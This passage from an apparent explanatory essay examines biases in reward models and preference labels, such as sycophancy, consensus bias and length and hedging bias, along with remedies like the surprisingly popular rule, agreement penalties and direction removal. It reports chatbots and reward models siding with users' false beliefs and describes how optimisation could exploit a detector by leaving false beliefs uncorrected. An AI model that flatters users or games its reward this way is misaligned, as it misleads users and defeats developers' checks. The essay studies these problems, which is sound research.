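Raters working outside their own subject would do better with more time and a search engine. Students fact-checked a set of Chatbot Arena votes, and their results suggest that 5% to 10% of the votes were wrong for factual reasons, so better checking could correct at most about one vote in ten there. Checking is expensive, since a rater who spends ten minutes on each pair labels only a fifth as many pairs as one who spends two minutes. It may still be worthwhile, because extra labels from people who share a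 misconception don't correct it. It is hard to find direct measurements of how much expertise, time or tools reduce any of these biases.

If the author-coupling conjecture is right, having someone other than the prompt's author judge the answers would reduce sycophancy, but it would do little to reduce the bias toward beliefs that most people share.

Developers can also keep every rater's vote instead of reducing each pair to one verdict. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) criticises the usual way of pooling diverse raters' preferences as opaque or flawed. Leaving out divided pairs can strengthen the bias. *HelpSteer3-Preference* used three to five raters per pair and did not train reward models on pairs where their votes cancelled out. Suppose four raters judge each desert pair, and developers drop the ties and keep the majority's choice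 for the rest. The Sahara answer would then win 71% of the remaining labels, and its lead in reward would rise from 0.36 to about 0.88. Keeping every vote avoids this increase, but the reward model would still wrongly favour the Sahara answer.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Some raters may know the right answer even when nobody can identify them. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose asking each person to answer and to predict how others will answer. Their rule picks the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average, even if another answer gets more votes.

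Suppose 35% of raters say that Antarctica is the largest desert and 65% say the Sahara. On average, the raters predict that only 23.5% will say Antarctica. Antarctica's actual share is 11.5 points higher than predicted, so the rule picks Antarctica.

A simple model with invented figures shows why this should work. Raters aren't sure whether Antarctica or the Sahara is the larger desert, but they know that 35% of people would name Antarctica if it were larger and 15% would if it were not. Before considering their own memories, they all give Antarctica a 39% chance of being larger. Raters who remember Antarctica as larger treat that memory as evidence and use Bayes' rule to raise their estimate to 60%. They therefore expect 0.60 × 35% + 0.40 × 15% = 27% of people to name Antarctica. Raters who remember the Sahara as larger lower their estimate to 33% and expect 21.6%. Antarctica is in fact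 larger, so 35% of raters name it, and the average prediction across all raters is 23.5%.

Nobody in this model is certain, so every prediction falls between 15% and 35%. If Antarctica is the largest, the real vote is 35%, which must exceed the average prediction. Otherwise the real vote is 15%, which must fall below the average prediction, so the rule gives the correct answer in both cases.

People seem to behave roughly like this. When Prelec and colleagues asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most wrongly said yes and expected almost everyone to agree. Those who said no expected to be in the minority. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, because both groups were about equally confident.

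Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. The general knowledge study was the only one that used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, so it is probably the best guide to how the rule would work with crowdworkers who label chatbot answers. The rule also had less room to change the result in that study, because most of the predicted votes were close to an even split.

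The rule works only if the informed minority realises it is a minority. If the raters who named Antarctica expected more than about 60% of people to agree with them, the average prediction would exceed 35% and the rule would pick the Sahara. The same would happen if more than 43% of all raters found the prediction too hard and guessed 50%.

It also needs many raters. In the model above, with five raters, the rule would pick Antarctica whenever at least two of them named it, which happens 57% of the time. A majority vote would pick it only 24% of the time. But if the Sahara were the largest desert, the rule would wrongly pick Antarctica 16% of the time, compared with 3% for a majority vote.

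The rule can also fail on fringe beliefs, because people may underestimate how many others hold them. If 5% of people said that the Earth is flat and everyone else had predicted 2%, the rule would select "flat" as the correct answer. This can't happen in the ideal model, which assumes that people know how many would hold the belief if it were false.

Trials of the rule on preference labels are hard to find, and there may be none. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) tested it on answers from language models, estimating the predictions from statistical relations between those answers. The rule did no better than a majority vote. The paper attributes this to language models showing less of the systematic bias that the rule relies on in people. This explanation may not hold for popular misconceptions, which many models could have learned from similar text.

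Preference labels would add other problems, because raters choose the better answer rather than the true one, and a long answer can be surprisingly popular because of its tone. Raters could also misreport their predictions to help a favourite. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest the *Bayesian truth serum*, which scores each answer by the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. Here the scores would be about +0.40 for Antarctica and −0.16 for the Sahara. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses this score to train language models, and mentions earlier work showing that honesty is not always the best strategy when only three people take part.

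In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed payments for comparisons under which each rater does best by reporting honestly if the others do. This could discourage careless labels, but a rater who mistakenly believes the Sahara is the world's largest desert would still choose that answer.

### A penalty for agreeing

Developers can also correct the reward without changing the labels. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops optimisation from making a chatbot more sycophantic. On prompts that convey a false belief, they subtract an amount λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with that belief.

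Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average of exp(r / β) over the agreeing and correcting answers, with β as the KL coefficient. Without a penalty, the best policy agrees with probability

p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

The penalty multiplies m₁ by exp(−λ / β). The probability of agreeing therefore stays at p when m₁ · exp(−λ / β) = m₀, which gives

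λ = β · log(m₁ / m₀)

If this is negative, optimisation already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero.

Suppose the user says "I think it's the Sahara", all the agreeing answers have the same score, and all the corrections score 0.36 less. Then m₁ / m₀ is exp(0.36 / β), and the penalty λ is 0.36 for any β, which cancels the gap in scores. With β at 0.2, a chatbot that agrees half the time before training still does so afterwards. Without the penalty, it would agree 86% of the time.

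When scores vary, the right penalty can be much smaller than the average gap. In the earlier example, where one correction in every 100 scores very high, the average gap is 0.95, but a penalty of 0.09 is enough when β is 1, and none is needed when β is 0.2.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this policy is the closest, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary training would produce, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model. It preserves, for example, the reward's influence on which correction the chatbot gives. But where the penalty is needed, the chatbot ends up exactly as sycophantic as the starting model. A developer who knew which beliefs were false would have little reason to settle for that level of sycophancy.

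Calculating a penalty for every prompt is impractical, so the paper also proposes a single penalty that keeps *average* agreement from rising. This can miss increases on some prompts. Suppose the reward is 0.36 higher for agreement than for correction on 35% of prompts, and 0.36 lower on the rest. With β at 0.2, average agreement falls from 50% to 39%, so the single penalty is zero, even though agreement rises to 86% on the prompts where it earns the higher reward.

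The penalty also needs a detector that recognises agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that any detector will make mistakes and that optimisation may exploit them. For example, a chatbot could learn to leave a false belief uncorrected without openly endorsing it. The researchers have not tested the penalty's benefits in training.

Papadatos and Freedman had already tried something similar in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a linear probe on the activations of UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model. Activations are the internal numbers a model computes as it processes a text. The probe is a weighted sum of these numbers that should be positive for sycophantic answers and negative for others. The researchers scaled the probe's score so that it typically varied three-quarters as much as the original reward, then subtracted it from that reward.

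Papadatos and Freedman tested the corrected reward on feedback about 300 poems, which the user claimed to like or dislike. They generated up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the user's opinion influenced the feedback more under the original reward and less under the corrected one. A poem has no correct verdict, so this shows a change in tone rather than fewer false statements. The penalty also applied to every prompt, including those where agreeing with the user would have been right. They caution that probes can be brittle, and leave the trade-off with other aspects of performance to later work.

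### Removing a direction from the reward model

Two years later, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *One Bias After Another*, using five reward models: three recent ones from the Skywork family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one called DeBERTa. They calculated the difference between a model's average activations for answers with and without a feature such as hedging. This difference gives a direction in the space of activations, and they removed each answer's component along that direction before the model calculated its score.

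| Bias | What the reward models did | Effect of removing the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | DeBERTa favoured long answers, and several newer models penalised them | Bias fell in both cases |
| Uncertainty | Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged | Bias fell in all five |
| Position | Scores depended on an answer's place in a list | Variation fell in three |
| Agreement with the user | Chose the user's wrong answer on 24% to 63% of questions | No reduction without a loss elsewhere |
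| Style of particular language models | Rewards rose or fell slightly with resemblance to a model's style | Judged unsuitable for this remedy |

The newer models' developers had trained them on data meant to remove the preference for long answers, which probably caused their bias against length. These models sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

The bias against uncertainty matters for unfamiliar claims because an honest answer about a new finding often has to be tentative. In the test, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer made some reward models score it below a wrong one. After the correction, the models still scored direct answers higher on questions they could answer, but scored hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong.

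The strength of the correction has to suit the reward model. In a related test, Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the level of confidence a reward model preferred in an answer and the answer's correctness. Removing the relevant directions completely raised it from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the best Skywork model chose it 24% of the time, the Allen Institute's model 58% and DeBERTa 63%. When the user suggested the correct answer, DeBERTa chose it only 60% of the time, even though it had answered all of these questions correctly without a suggestion. So some of the apparent sycophancy must be a reaction to any change in the prompt.

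When the correction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other losses. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement and useful signals are mixed together in the reward model's activations. This is plausible because users are often right.

The style result measures how much more predictable an answer was to one language model than to the others. This differs from typicality bias because subtracting the other models' predictability removes most of what makes a text typical in general. The correlations with reward averaged only about 0.1, although some reached 0.2 to 0.4.

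The corrections that worked lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly. Average accuracy was 70.1% before any correction and 69.3% after all three together. The researchers counted any loss under 5 points as acceptable, which is generous given that the top five models on the leaderboard are only about 5 points apart.

### When one bias replaces another

Penalizing long answers can make a chatbot less accurate in ways that a benchmark misses. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama chatbot against one of the Skywork reward models, with and without a penalty on long answers. As they increased the penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer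 who relied on that test would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged.

Removing the reward for one feature also affects others that tend to accompany it. Suppose length and hedging follow bell curves in the starting model's answers, and the reward is a weighted sum of the two. If g is the reward for each standard deviation of length, then removing it changes the average amount of hedging by

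−ρ · g / β

standard deviations, where ρ is the correlation between length and hedging. With g and β both at 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5, the chatbot hedges half a standard deviation less, even though the reward for hedging itself is the same as before. If long answers in the starting model hedged no more than short ones, the same correction would have no such effect.

The side effects therefore depend on the starting model, but a benchmark of ready-made answers doesn't account for that model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction, with identical benchmark results, can succeed with one starting model, replace one bias with another in a second, and overcorrect in a third. Developers couldn't distinguish these cases even if they knew the true quality of every benchmark answer. They have to train a policy or use best-of-N sampling, then measure both the targeted bias and other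 biases in the resulting answers.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published remedies, and none came with enough evidence to rule out a substitution. They retested the direction-removal method from *One Bias After Another*, which several of them had helped develop. It improved results for four of the five reward models.

The training experiment doesn't show that higher confidence caused the loss of accuracy. The penalty may have harmed the answers directly by making them too short, while confidence rose at the same time. Either way, the practical lesson for a developer is much the same.

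A length penalty could encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 chatbot answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and prompt. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

### Rewards that check the answer

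Raters' beliefs matter much less when a program can check the answer, for example by running code or verifying a proof. Shapira and colleagues point out that a bias in such a reward comes from a mistake in specifying the check rather than from human preferences.

Checking a chatbot's answer to "Which desert is the largest on Earth?" requires an answer key, and an author who wrongly believes it is the Sahara will put that in the key. Claims that experts still debate have no reliable key. Checking only the final answer also ignores the rest of the reply, so a chatbot could pass by naming the right desert even if it repeats a myth in the next sentence.

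Nor do checkable rewards necessarily improve behaviour on other questions, as OLMo 3's late rise in sycophancy showed.

### Which popular beliefs are false?

An agreement penalty applies only to prompts that convey a false belief. An equivalent penalty for consensus bias would apply only to questions whose popular answer is wrong. But a developer with a complete list of those questions could train the chatbot on the right answers instead, so a penalty is most useful for misconceptions that nobody has listed.

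Developers could instead penalise every popular answer, true or false. Suppose each question has one popular answer and one rival, and the popular answer is right for 90% of questions and the rival for the rest. The starting model gives the two equally often, and β is 0.2. If the reward model scores every popular answer 0.36 above its rival, the trained chatbot is right 79% of the time. A penalty of 0.36 would make the two scores equal and reduce accuracy to 50%.

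The penalty works better if the reward model's scores partly track truth. If popular truths lead by 1.5 and popular falsehoods by 0.36, the same penalty raises accuracy from 91% to 95%, because popular truths keep most of their lead after losing 0.36. A blanket penalty could therefore help without a list of false beliefs, as long as popular truths tend to have larger leads than popular falsehoods.

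Researchers could check this by scoring known misconceptions alongside popular truths, using half of the questions to choose a penalty and the rest to test it. Even a good result might not carry over to misconceptions that nobody has noticed, since a reward model's training data probably contains fewer corrections of those.

Only differences in reward matter, so a penalty on all popular answers has the same effect as an equal bonus for all unpopular ones. A bonus that grows with unfamiliarity would be more dangerous, because a question usually has few correct answers and many strange wrong ones, and optimisation would favour the strangest answers the chatbot could produce. If the reward model also penalised hedging, the chatbot would learn to state those wrong answers confidently.

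Typicality bias is easier to reduce, because developers can compare two wordings of a claim without knowing whether the claim is true. They could use such pairs for counterfactual fine-tuning, or leave the reward model unchanged and use verbalized sampling to get more varied answers. Overcorrecting would favour odd or muddled prose.

The surprisingly popular rule and having raters check every claim could both reduce consensus bias without anyone knowing beforehand which beliefs are false. But both methods rely on knowledge that some raters already have or can look up, and in January 1983 very few doctors had any reason to think that bacteria caused ulcers. For a claim that new, developers would have to give the reward model the evidence and train it to adjust its scores in response. They could train it on old scientific disputes, provided they included theories that failed and used a model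 whose earlier training data didn't reveal the outcomes.
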